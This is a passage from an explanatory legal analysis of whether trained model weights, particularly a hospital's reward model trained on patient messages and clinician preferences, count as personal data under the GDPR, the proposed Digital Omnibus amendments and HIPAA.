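Hospital A could skip all these tests if the weights of a trained model never contained personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI), one of Germany's regional regulators, argued that the weights of language models don't. According to its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, storing a language model on a hospital's server is not processing personal data. Under this view, patients have rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and the hospital can lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that August that the paper had proved controversial.

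Nearly everyone in this dispute has had text-writing models in mind. Some of the arguments change when the model returns only a score.

### The Hamburg argument

HmbBfDI reasoned as follows:

1. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns numerical relationships between tokens and does not keep the text.
2. Neither a token nor such a relationship relates to a person. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only that "ller" often follows "Mü".
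3. If somebody gets a model to repeat training data, that doesn't prove in law that the model stored personal data.
4. Therefore the model contains no personal data, and storing it is not processing.

The first step is broadly accurate, but it only describes a format. David Rosenthal of the Swiss law firm VISCHER replied within days, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), that the image file of a scanned CV is also just a list of numbers until software displays it. HmbBfDI had considered a similar comparison, with encrypted files, and answered that no key can restore the complete training data from a model. That is true, but one recovered sentence about Marta would be personal data even if the other 11,999 pairs could never be recovered.

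In support of the second step, HmbBfDI compared tokens with the information in earlier CJEU cases, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Those identifiers point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, while a token such as "ller" doesn't. Rosenthal replied that HmbBfDI should have considered the weights as a whole. GPT-4o reliably gives Donald Trump's date of birth when asked, so the weights together must hold a connection between him and that date that no single fragment holds. This seems right, since a medical file relates to a person even though the individual letters in it don't.

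HmbBfDI gave two reasons for the third step. A model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and a deliberate attack may require disproportionate effort or break German criminal law, and in either case it wouldn't count as a means of identification. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200. HmbBfDI objected that this covered 25 million queries but not the team's expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

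Those obstacles mostly disappear at Hospital A. Its staff can query their own model without breaking into anything, and they can quickly compare a result with the 12,000 pairs. Outsiders without the pairs would find it harder to check their results.

The second step is more convincing for a pooled reward model than for a chatbot, because no question will make the reward model output a date of birth. But the step fails for a model with a vector for each rater, even on HmbBfDI's own terms, because such a vector resembles the coded consent string from the IAB Europe case, which HmbBfDI gives as an example of personal data. The step also does not account for clinician C-41, whose view on lithium is visible in the pooled model's scores although no single weight refers to C-41.

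HmbBfDI wrote in a footnote that a membership inference test indicates how probable it is that a record was used in training, not whether the model stores that record. That distinction is fair if storage is the issue, but a model can reveal that a patient wrote to a psychiatric clinic's chatbot without storing any of her message. For a model that returns only scores, this kind of inference is a larger concern than copied text.

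### Where the authorities stand now

The Danish authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023. According to HmbBfDI, the Danish guidance treats an AI model as the result of processing personal data and compares it to a statistical report, which isn't personal data if it contains only aggregated findings. The comparison suits a pooled reward model better than a chatbot. But a statistical report can still expose someone if one of its categories contains only one person, as with C-41 among the lithium raters.

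Both positions predate the EDPB's Opinion of December 2024, which rejected any general rule that trained models are anonymous. It is unclear whether the Danish authority has formally revised its guidance. The Hamburg authority's (HmbBfDI) annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, states that the Opinion replaces the Hamburg paper and that the authority now applies the Opinion.

There were earlier signs of this change. In May 2025, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told Facebook and Instagram users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. Influence isn't the same as storage, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the authority's earlier view, but the two are hard to reconcile. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*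 (2025), by the law professor Pesch, reports from two independent sources that the authority expressly gave up that view at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, in the same case, the authority doubted that Meta could rely without qualification on removing details such as credit card numbers to reduce the risk.

The annual report also covers software that detects dangerous movements on camera. The Hamburg police wanted to improve it by training its model on footage from two city squares. The developer, a Fraunhofer research institute, told HmbBfDI that the model stores only abstract parameters, and that reconstructing particular scenes was practically impossible because the Hamburg footage was a very small part of the training data. HmbBfDI reported these claims without objecting and had no serious concerns about the training.

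Hospital A could cite this case, but it would offer limited support because the authority was relaying a developer's assurance, and its report describes no attack on the finished model. The hospital may also be unable to argue dilution. If it trains a new scoring layer on a frozen language model, that layer is trained only on the hospital's 12,000 pairs.

In July and August 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, asked for views on personal data in language models. Two members of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), presented the results the following January in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. They counted 30 responses, more than half from business. One sixth of all respondents said that language models are always anonymous, one sixth said that they never are, and two thirds wanted risk assessed case by case. The presentation doesn't announce an official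 position, but it notes that the "always anonymous" view contradicts the EDPB's Opinion and that fully anonymising an AI model is usually not reliably possible.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which had asked the EDPB for the Opinion, still uses it as a reference. The glossary of the Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, refers to it as the "AI Opinion". The French authority, the CNIL, followed the same approach in guidance issued in July 2025, and expects developers who train on personal data to examine whether their models have memorised it. The British regulator, the ICO, is outside the EDPB and not bound by the Opinion, but in December 2024 it rejected developers' general claim that generative models store no personal data. It referred to its own 2020 guidance, under which AI models can contain such data.

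None of these authorities, except possibly the Danish one, still appears to defend the view that weights are always anonymous. But they have mainly discussed language models, and none of these documents deals with a reward model.

### Attacks, copies and queries

The academic argument began before chatbots were common. In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that a model may be personal data if it is vulnerable to membership inference or model inversion. In an inversion attack, someone who knows a few facts about a person uses the model's output to infer another. The model then resembles pseudonymised data, because it reveals something about a person when combined with additional information.

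This argument applies to reward models better than most of the later arguments do, because neither attack needs the model to generate text. The neighbour who tries different versions of patient P-2291's message and compares the scores is attempting an inversion. But vulnerability in principle isn't enough under the EDPB's test, and no published study seems to show how often such attacks succeed against a separately trained reward model.

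In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue from copyright law that a model contains a training text if somebody can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text from the model, even if the copy is spread over many weights and nobody can point to its location. This is a good answer to the claim that a model only learns patterns, since a sufficiently detailed pattern is a copy. But the argument is of little use for a pooled scorer, because nobody has shown that a patient's message can be reconstructed from one. It applies more directly to the underlying language model, if somebody restores the layer that predicts words.

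A fuller case for treating language models as personal data comes from Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They give four replies to the Danish and Hamburg authorities:

- The format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR.
- Unlike a statistical report, a language model can respond to a person's name with information about that person.
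- Personal data doesn't have to be accurate, so it doesn't help that a model's output is often wrong.
- Researchers can locate and edit facts about people inside a model.

For the last point, the researchers edited GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Before the edit, the model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterward it answered "Macron", and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. But it still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in different words.

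The experiment is good evidence that weights can hold a fact about a named person and that removing it is difficult. The researchers chose a famous person to avoid exposing anyone else, and write that their argument applies to any personal data. The legal argument does apply that broadly, but the experiment can't show that a model also retains a fact about someone like Marta, who is mentioned only once.

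The replies about format and accuracy apply unchanged to a reward model, but the reply about queries applies only in part. Hospital A can only compare the scores of sentences that somebody has already written, because its scorer can't generate an account of what happened to Marta. To repeat the editing experiment, the hospital would have to find a fact about a person that changes the scores, then show that changing a few weights removes that effect.

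Nolte and colleagues also read the EDPB as requiring that it be impossible to isolate, link or infer personal data. That is stricter than the EDPB's own test, which requires only that the likelihood be insignificant.

Pesch agrees that today's general-purpose language models are personal data, since researchers have extracted training data from all the important ones, and a question as simple as "Who is...?" can be enough. But she says that people can extract much less from other machine learning models. Generative models are partly meant to reproduce pieces of what they learned, such as common phrases. A reward model has a different purpose, which is a reason to expect it to leak less, though this would still need to be measured.

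Pesch's consultation response also considers organisations that fine-tune an existing language model on their own files. She would focus on the data they added and how they use the result, as long as the fine-tuning doesn't make the older data easier to extract. Hospital A could then concentrate on its own patients and clinicians instead of answering for everybody whose details Meta once collected from the web. But Pesch is writing about how to assess risk and compliance, while the Opinion's test for anonymity covers everyone whose data went into the training, with no exception for data that an earlier developer used.

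### The prompt as a key

In his article for VISCHER, Rosenthal takes a position between the Hamburg paper and its academic critics. He argues that a language model can hold information about people, but only a suitable prompt makes that information readable, so the prompt is one of the means of identification. The model contains personal data for a particular user only if that user is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt and can identify the person in the output. The same weights could therefore contain personal data for a public chatbot's operator but none for a company that uses them to correct grammar.

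This fits the CJEU's relative standard and explains why an unused copy on a server may be harmless. But it depends heavily on motive, because Rosenthal would ask whether users have an interest in writing the prompt, not just whether they could. The EDPB is wary of arguments from motive in its 2026 draft. Typing a different question takes almost no effort, so a lack of interest is a weaker barrier than a missing code file, for example.

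A reward model only scores the text it is given, so anyone using it to learn about a person must supply most of the information themselves. To learn from the scores that Marta lost a baby, the neighbour must already have guessed it and written it down, and the model can at best confirm the guess. C-41's opinion is much easier to obtain, because a manager only needs to score a few invented answers about lithium. When the hospital uses the model to rate chatbot drafts, nobody is asking about C-41, so on Rosenthal's account the weights might contain no personal data in that use, but would contain it for a manager who started to ask. It seems odd for the same file to change status depending on what a manager wants to find out, and the hospital could hardly organise its compliance around that.

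Rosenthal also suggests a practical test of whether a model has stored a fact or is inventing it: vary the question and the amount of randomness in the model's answers. When asked for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems, GPT-4o consistently gave the same month and year but different days. Rosenthal concluded that the model had stored the month and year and was guessing the day. A scorer has no such randomness to vary, since the same input should always produce the same score. Hospital A could still vary the wording, but stable scores could reflect a sound medical rule rather than stored information about P-2291, so the hospital would also need the comparison with a model trained without P-2291's pairs.

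Rosenthal's expectation that a model keeps mainly what appears often in its training data is less reassuring for a small medical dataset. Language models have to compress their training data. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 for every weight. Hospital A's dataset is so small that, if the hospital trained the whole network on it, nothing would have to be lost for lack of space. His point holds better for a small scoring layer. In either case, Marta's loss appears in one message and C-41's opinion in up to 200 pairs, so the opinion is more likely to be retained.

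### Judging the whole system

Some participants think the argument about storage addresses the wrong question, because people are harmed by the use of a model, not its existence. The Hamburg authority has kept this view from its original paper. In its annual report, it compares the model to an engine and the complete AI system to the vehicle, and it focuses supervision on the system's safeguards.

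In October 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) completed its review of LLMoin, an AI assistant for the city's public administration. It found that filters and standing instructions to the model sufficiently limited the risk that somebody would extract personal data, given that only a limited group of staff could use the system. It didn't require proof that the underlying language model was anonymous.

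Pesch likewise wants regulators to assess a specific model in a specific use. For example, a feature that transcribes voice messages is far less likely to output personal training data than a public chatbot. A reward model that runs inside the hospital and only ranks drafts is similarly limited in what it can output. Ruschemeier, in *Generative AI and Data Protection*, also argues for a contextual approach, but warns that all stages of a model's life can fall under the GDPR, from collecting the data to applying the model to individuals, and that uncontrolled reuse by others increases the risks.

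That warning matters for Hospital A because its safeguards work only while it hosts the model for Hospitals B and C. If it sends them the weights instead, each hospital will build its own system without those safeguards, so Hospital A has to know what the weights themselves can reveal. Judging the whole system is therefore a sensible way to regulate a hosted model, but it can't replace assessing the weights when an organisation gives them away.

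### Songs and photographs in the weights

Copyright cases are the closest courts have come to deciding what weights contain. On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the court found infringing copies in both the chatbot's answers and the language model. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a simplified version of a song.

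A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The court held that the weights are the product of patterns and features learned in training, and that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The law firm prefers this reasoning. It objects to comparing a language model to an MP3 file, because the file always plays the same song, while the model produces its output from probabilities.

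The Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026, in its case against the music generator Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) describes the allegation that Suno had stored German hits and used them to produce results that were hard to tell from the originals. A central question was whether the AI stores the songs, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). Suno may no longer copy those songs or train on them without permission. *GEMA gewinnt gegen Suno* (2026) reported at the time that the judgment was not yet final and that the OpenAI case was under appeal.

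The Munich court's answer to the format argument also applies to data protection. If a lyric can be present in a set of numbers, so can a sentence about a patient. But copyright protects expression, whereas data protection covers the facts. A paraphrase of P-2291's message may not copy any substantial phrase, yet it is still about Marta. A model could therefore contain personal data even if it contains no infringing copies.

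The same weights can also be personal data for Hospital A and anonymous for a research institute, while the status of a copy doesn't depend on who can identify the songwriter. GEMA had to prove that particular works were infringed, but a controller that calls its model anonymous has to show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every person in the training data.

Neither judgment resolves much about whether a pooled reward model contains personal data. The Munich court relied on lyrics that the chatbot produced, whereas a reward model outputs only numbers. The objection about probabilities doesn't help the hospital either, since a reward model gives the same input the same score every time. The London court's description of weights fits a reward model well, but it wouldn't make one anonymous. The model learned C-41's opinion on lithium as a pattern from 200 choices, and under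 the GDPR a pattern can be about a person.

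## Health and other sensitive data, and the proposed changes to the GDPR

An organisation needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to process personal data. It also needs an exception under Article 9 to process special categories of data. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation.

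The legal meaning of "sensitive" is narrower than the ordinary one. It does not cover a bank customer's debts, but a payment to a fertility clinic can reveal information about the customer's health, which it does cover.

Article 9 bans the use of such data, with ten exceptions. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), the CJEU confirmed that an exception does not replace the ordinary legal ground, so Hospital A needs both. The exceptions most likely to cover training a reward model on patients' messages are explicit consent, research, and the provision of care.

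### Consent, care and research

To give explicit consent, a patient would have to agree specifically to the training after the hospital had explained it, and she could withdraw her consent later. She must also be free to refuse, so the hospital can't require her to agree before the chatbot will answer her. Patient P-2291 can consent for herself but not for Marta, and the information about Marta's lost pregnancy is Marta's health data. The hospital has no way to contact Marta, so it would have to remove relatives' details from the messages before relying on consent.

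The care exception covers processing necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, under a law or a contract with a health professional. Someone bound by professional secrecy must do the processing or take responsibility for it. Answering P-2291's question clearly qualifies. Keeping her message to improve answers for later patients is less certain to qualify. The GDPR's preamble mentions quality control in connection with managing health services, so Hospital A can argue that the exception covers a model it uses on its own chatbot. The argument is much weaker if another organisation wants the model for its own purposes.

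The research exception needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and national rules differ. In France, a hospital normally has to follow one of the CNIL's standard methodologies or get the CNIL's authorisation. Unlike consent, the research exception can cover Marta as well as her sister. It is probably the best fit for a joint project with Hospitals B and C that has a protocol and publishes its results, but routine tuning of a chatbot is hard to classify as research.

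### Data that reveals health or belief by inference

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counts as processing special category data, because a reader can work out the person's sexual orientation by comparison or deduction. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners.

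The court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the pharmacist had not asked customers for explicit consent. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, thought too little could be inferred from the orders about anyone's health, since people also buy medicines for others. The court disagreed and held that the order details are health data even for medicines sold without a prescription, and even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

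Suppose a patient at Hospital A asks the chatbot about depression and clicks thumbs-down on the answer. The hospital's log now links her to a question about depression. After *Lindenapotheke*, that record seems to count as health data because the question probably concerns her own health, even though she may have asked for a friend and may only have thought the answer was badly written. Deleting the text and keeping only "patient P-0834, answer 512, thumbs-down" doesn't change this while the hospital can look up answer 512.

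A clinician's ratings of answers about abortion contain no information about the clinician's health, but someone might infer a religious or philosophical belief from them. A colleague might do so if C-17 consistently prefers answers that steer patients away from abortion when the alternatives are medically just as good, but not if C-17 prefers an answer because it gives the correct legal time limit. This inference is weaker than one from a partner's name, because C-17 could be following a guideline. The CJEU has not said how probable an inference must be for data to count as sensitive.

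The ban in Article 9 can apply even if the colleague is wrong, because the CJEU held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that it doesn't matter whether the information revealed is correct or whether the organisation was looking for it. Hospital A would also struggle to find an exception, because the care exception hardly fits a clinician's beliefs and employees may not feel free to refuse consent. A model with a vector for each rater makes the problem worse, since it could condense the whole pattern into a number stored under C-17's code. The simplest precaution is to remove the clinician codes from the abortion pairs.

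### One sensitive pair in a reward model

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also dealt with mixed data. The German competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from other websites and apps without their consent. Under paragraph 89 of the judgment, if an organisation collects a set of data as a block and can't separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies.

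Hospital A's dataset consists of medical questions, so the hospital needs an exception anyway. Paragraph 89 matters more for a bank that has collected 12,000 pairs about mortgages, one of which mentions a customer's chemotherapy. The bank can find that pair and delete it from the dataset, but once it has trained a reward model, it can't isolate and remove the pair's influence on the weights. If the weights are personal data, that one pair seems to make the entire model special category data.

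The step from the dataset to the weights is the weak point. Paragraph 89 covers datasets that contain a sensitive item, but a model can be trained on such an item without containing it. Hospital A's weights might be personal data only because they reveal what C-41 thinks about lithium. That is a professional opinion, which is neither health data about C-41 nor, ordinarily, a religious or philosophical belief. In that case, the model would be personal data but not special category data, even though all 12,000 pairs concern medicine.

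But if the neighbour could confirm from the scores that Marta lost a baby, the weights would hold a sensitive fact that nobody can separate from the rest, and paragraph 89 would plausibly cover the whole file. Hospital A could object that it produced the weights instead of collecting them, but that wouldn't help Hospital B, which receives the file as a single block. No court appears to have applied paragraph 89 to a trained model.

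### What the Commission proposed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and AI. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its backers said it would save €5 billion by 2029. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI part, which postponed deadlines under the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The GDPR part is still under negotiation.

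The Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May, reproduces them:

- Information is not personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person.
- It is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means which that organisation is reasonably likely to use.
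- It does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

The first two sentences stay fairly close to the Banco Popular judgment. The third departs from the case law. Under the case law, the information can become personal data for the sender too, but the Commission's explanatory text would make it personal data "only for those third parties". The Commission would also have gained the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

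According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, a new Article 88c would have confirmed that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. Many developers already do. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out the present conditions: the organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, need the personal data for it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

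The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in AI models or their training data. A developer would have to take measures to keep such data out and remove any it still found. If removal took disproportionate effort, for instance because it meant rebuilding the model, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

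### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly wanted legal certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued for the new definition because it would write the relative standard of identifiability into the GDPR. An institute that can't identify anyone could then cite the regulation instead of a line of judgments. Supporters also have a practical point about leftover sensitive data. A developer that filters its data carefully will still miss some mentions of illnesses, and the present Article 9 has no exception designed for that.

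The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The two bodies were more accommodating on other points, supporting a common definition of scientific research and, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, asking for clarity on the scope of the exception for leftover sensitive data.

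EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that the new definition would make compliance harder because organisations would have to reclassify each dataset whenever it moved between holders, which large companies could do more easily than small ones. It describes the burden well, but the CJEU's relative standard already imposes much of that burden, so the objection is partly to existing law.

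Critics have attacked the rule on legitimate interest most fiercely. *AI* (2026), from noyb, the privacy group around Max Schrems, calls the version that the member states approved in October a "digital expropriation" and says the law would presume that AI companies' interests prevail. Cornelißen reads the same provision as keeping the balancing test, because that test is part of legitimate interest under Article 6. The preamble to the May draft supports this reading, since it says that a person's interests can still override the developer's. But noyb has reason to worry about how companies would use the provision, and EDRi had warned in March that such a rule could create a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse.

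### The Council's position and the wait for Parliament

From February, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, resisted the new definition. In April its draft also rejected the rule on legitimate interest, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the Council restored the rule as Article 88bis in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026.

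Under that position, the GDPR's definition of personal data does not change. Cornelißen describes a new Article 25a that brings back part of the Commission's idea for pseudonymised data only. Such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people it describes, but passing it to someone who can would count as processing personal data. Processors would always remain subject to the GDPR. That would settle a point on which the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines are open to challenge.

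For AI, the Council would require safeguards and a right to object, whatever legal ground the organisation uses. noyb dismisses this as a reference to existing duties. That is mostly true, but the right to object currently covers only processing based on a public task or a legitimate interest, so the Council's version would extend it a little. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. This is a bigger obstacle for a large language model than for a reward model that a hospital can retrain on 12,000 pairs.

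*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council kept the exception for leftover sensitive data and says it added safeguards. According to Cornelißen, the exception covers only sensitive data that is in the training data incidentally, not data collected on purpose. The May draft had also required developers to check regularly that their protective measures work and to document the results.

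Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany reportedly objected to the handling of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it was not voting for stricter privacy rules. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that, so Hospital A has to plan under the present law.

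### What each version would change for Hospital A

Suppose the weights reveal C-41's opinion on lithium, and only Hospital A and one outside company can identify C-41. In the table, the weights count as pseudonymised data under the Council's Article 25a. If the weights are not pseudonymised data in that sense, the ordinary test of identifiability would still apply.

| Situation | Present law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
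|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A keeps the weights | Personal data | Personal data | Personal data |
| A contractor runs them for Hospital A | Personal data, under the EDPB's draft | Possibly not personal data for the contractor | Personal data |
| An independent institute holds them and keeps them to itself | Not personal data for the institute | Not personal data for the institute | Not personal data for the institute |
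| The institute sends them to the company that can identify C-41 | Personal data for both | Personal data for the company only | Personal data for the transfer and the company |

The Commission's proposal would therefore mainly benefit the organisations that receive Hospital A's model. C-41 would lose the most, because the institute could pass on the weights without having to consider who might recognise the opinion.

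The rule on legitimate interest could help a private hospital justify using its clinicians' ordinary clicks. A public hospital would more likely rely on its public task. Neither could use the rule for patients' messages, because legitimate interest is a ground under Article 6, not an exception under Article 9.

The exception for leftover data is little help with those messages either. Hospital A needs medical questions to train a medical reward model, and under the May draft, anyone who needs sensitive data must rely on the existing exceptions. Marta's lost pregnancy is closer to the kind of data the Commission meant to cover, since the hospital has no use for it. But the May draft also excludes sensitive data collected through prompts while an AI system is in use, which is how the hospital got Marta's details. The same exclusion would prevent the bank whose customer mentioned chemotherapy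 from using the exception. If the final law keeps that exclusion, the exception will rarely help with reward models trained on real users' feedback.

The exception might be more useful to Hospital A for the language model it started from, which may have learned about strangers' illnesses from web text. Hospital A can't remove that information without rebuilding a model somebody else made, so the exception could allow it to keep using the model. Sharing the weights with Hospitals B and C would still be difficult, because Hospital A would have to protect the remaining data from disclosure to third parties.

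## Reward models under HIPAA and other United States privacy law

A hospital in Ohio follows HIPAA rather than the GDPR. Whether HIPAA protects information depends on who holds it and whether it is individually identifiable health information.

### From health information to PHI

*§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the government's online copy of 45 CFR (eCFR), defines health information as any information, "whether oral or recorded in any form or medium", that a health care provider, health plan, employer or one of a few other bodies creates or receives. It must relate to someone's past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care. Such information is individually identifiable if it identifies the person, or if there is a reasonable basis to believe someone can use it to do so.

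Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information in any form, with a few exclusions. These include employment records that a hospital holds as an employer and information about people who died more than 50 years ago. A patient's messages can therefore remain PHI for 50 years after her death, whereas the GDPR protects only living people.

The words "any form or medium" make it hard to apply the Hamburg authority's original argument that model weights by their nature cannot contain personal data. If someone can use a file of numbers to learn about an identifiable patient's health, the format shouldn't matter.

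A provider is a covered entity only if it sends health information electronically in a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim, so a therapist who takes only cash may be outside HIPAA. Business associates include subcontractors, and one covered entity can be another's business associate. For example, if Hospital B trained a reward model for Hospital A, Hospital B would be Hospital A's business associate for that work.

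Patient P-2291's message is PHI because Hospital A received it as a provider, it concerns her pregnancy and medicine, and the hospital's code file links it to her name.

### Marta and the clinicians

Marta has no rights under HIPAA over what her sister, P-2291, told the hospital about her. Under HHS's guidance on family medical histories, what a patient tells a provider about relatives is PHI about the patient, and only the patient can exercise rights over it. HIPAA therefore protects the fact that Marta lost a baby, but as part of her sister's record. This means P-2291 can authorise Hospital A to use her whole message, which she couldn't do on Marta's behalf in France.

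When clinician C-17 chooses answer A, the choice contains no information about C-17's own health, care or insurance, so it isn't health information about C-17. The exclusion for employment records matters only in unusual cases. For instance, if a manager notes that C-17 rated slowly one week because of migraines, the note is health information, but the exclusion covers it because the hospital holds it as C-17's employer. It would be strange to read the exclusion as removing protection from a patient's message because the manager had copied it into the same file.

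Clinician C-41's opinion on lithium was the strongest reason to treat the pooled reward model as personal data under the GDPR, but it is irrelevant under HIPAA, as are the vectors stored under each clinician's code. An American hospital's HIPAA analysis can therefore focus on information about its patients.

### Removing 18 identifiers

Safe Harbor, one of the two ways to de-identify PHI, is a checklist in 45 CFR 164.514. According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), the hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier, including names, email addresses, biometric identifiers, full-face photographs and any other unique identifying code. It must delete every part of a date except the year and group all ages above 89 together. It must remove places smaller than a state, but can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The list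 applies to identifiers of the patient and of her relatives, employers and household members.

The hospital must remove all 18 categories of identifiers and also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare condition, which would fail the second requirement even after removing all 18 categories.

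Applied to the lithium record, Safe Harbor gives some surprising results:

| Part of the record | Result under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Patient code P-2291 | Can stay if the code is random and the hospital keeps the key to itself |
| "I'm 11 weeks pregnant" | Can stay, but the date of the message must go |
| Dr Lindqvist | Can stay, because the list doesn't cover providers' names |
| Marta | Must go, because she is a relative |
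| The sister's lost baby and the lithium | Can stay unless the hospital knows they could identify someone |
| Clinician code C-17 | Can stay |

Even without Marta's name, the record very probably still fits only one of Hospital A's patients. But under HHS's de-identification guidance, actual knowledge means clear and direct knowledge, and knowing generally that researchers have re-identified other datasets doesn't count. The hospital could probably keep the sentence about the lost baby if it had no particular reason to think the recipient would recognise the family. The porphyria patient is a harder case because she resembles the rural clinic's patient. Either way, the hospital would have to delete the town where she had dental surgery.

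Free text is the main practical difficulty. The hospital can delete the column of names from a database, but in 12,000 preference pairs a name can appear anywhere in the prompt, and either answer may repeat it. If the pairs contain 6,000 listed identifiers and a program finds 99% of them, 60 remain. Safe Harbor has no allowance for a small number of misses, so somebody would have to read the text as well.

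The University of Chicago's medical center gave Google patient records, including free-text notes and dates of service, to train models that predict medical events. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019 and argued that Google could identify people by combining the dates with its own location data. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that he lacked standing because he hadn't alleged that Google had tried to identify him, so it never decided whether the notes met HIPAA's de-identification standard. Rulings on such questions are rare because patients can't sue under HIPAA itself.

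### Safe Harbor and the weights

It makes more sense to check for identifiers that someone could extract from a reward model than to look for them in its weights. A scoring layer of 4,096 numbers has no name or date to delete, so on a literal reading it automatically passes the first condition. A generative reward model that mentions Marta's loss whenever somebody asks about lithium would also pass, which can't be the purpose of the rule. But if a hospital did find an extractable identifier, it couldn't simply delete it, as it could delete a name from a spreadsheet.

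The actual-knowledge condition also discourages hospitals from testing whether their models reveal patient data. If Hospital A attacks its own model and recovers a patient's details, it knows that the weights could identify someone, whereas without running the attack it can truthfully say it has no such knowledge. European law creates the opposite incentive, because authorities there expect test reports.

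The hospital can avoid most of this by de-identifying the pairs under Safe Harbor before it trains the reward model. HIPAA then no longer covers the training data, and weights derived from that data are probably not PHI.

### An expert's finding

The other route is Expert Determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results. John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert* quotes the rule, under which the risk is that an "anticipated recipient" could use the information, alone or with "other reasonably available information", to identify someone the information is about.

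Expert Determination is more flexible than Safe Harbor for the preference pairs. An expert could accept that a program will miss a few names, provided the overall risk stays very small. The expert could also require changes that Safe Harbor's list doesn't, such as replacing the sentence about Marta with "a relative had complications on this medicine".

Expert determination is also the better route for the weights, because an expert assesses what recipients could find out and can do so even when there are no names to delete. Hospital A's expert could list the people who will receive the model and what they may already know, run membership and extraction tests, and compare the model with others trained without particular patients' pairs. Hospital A could reuse much of this work for the EDPB's test.

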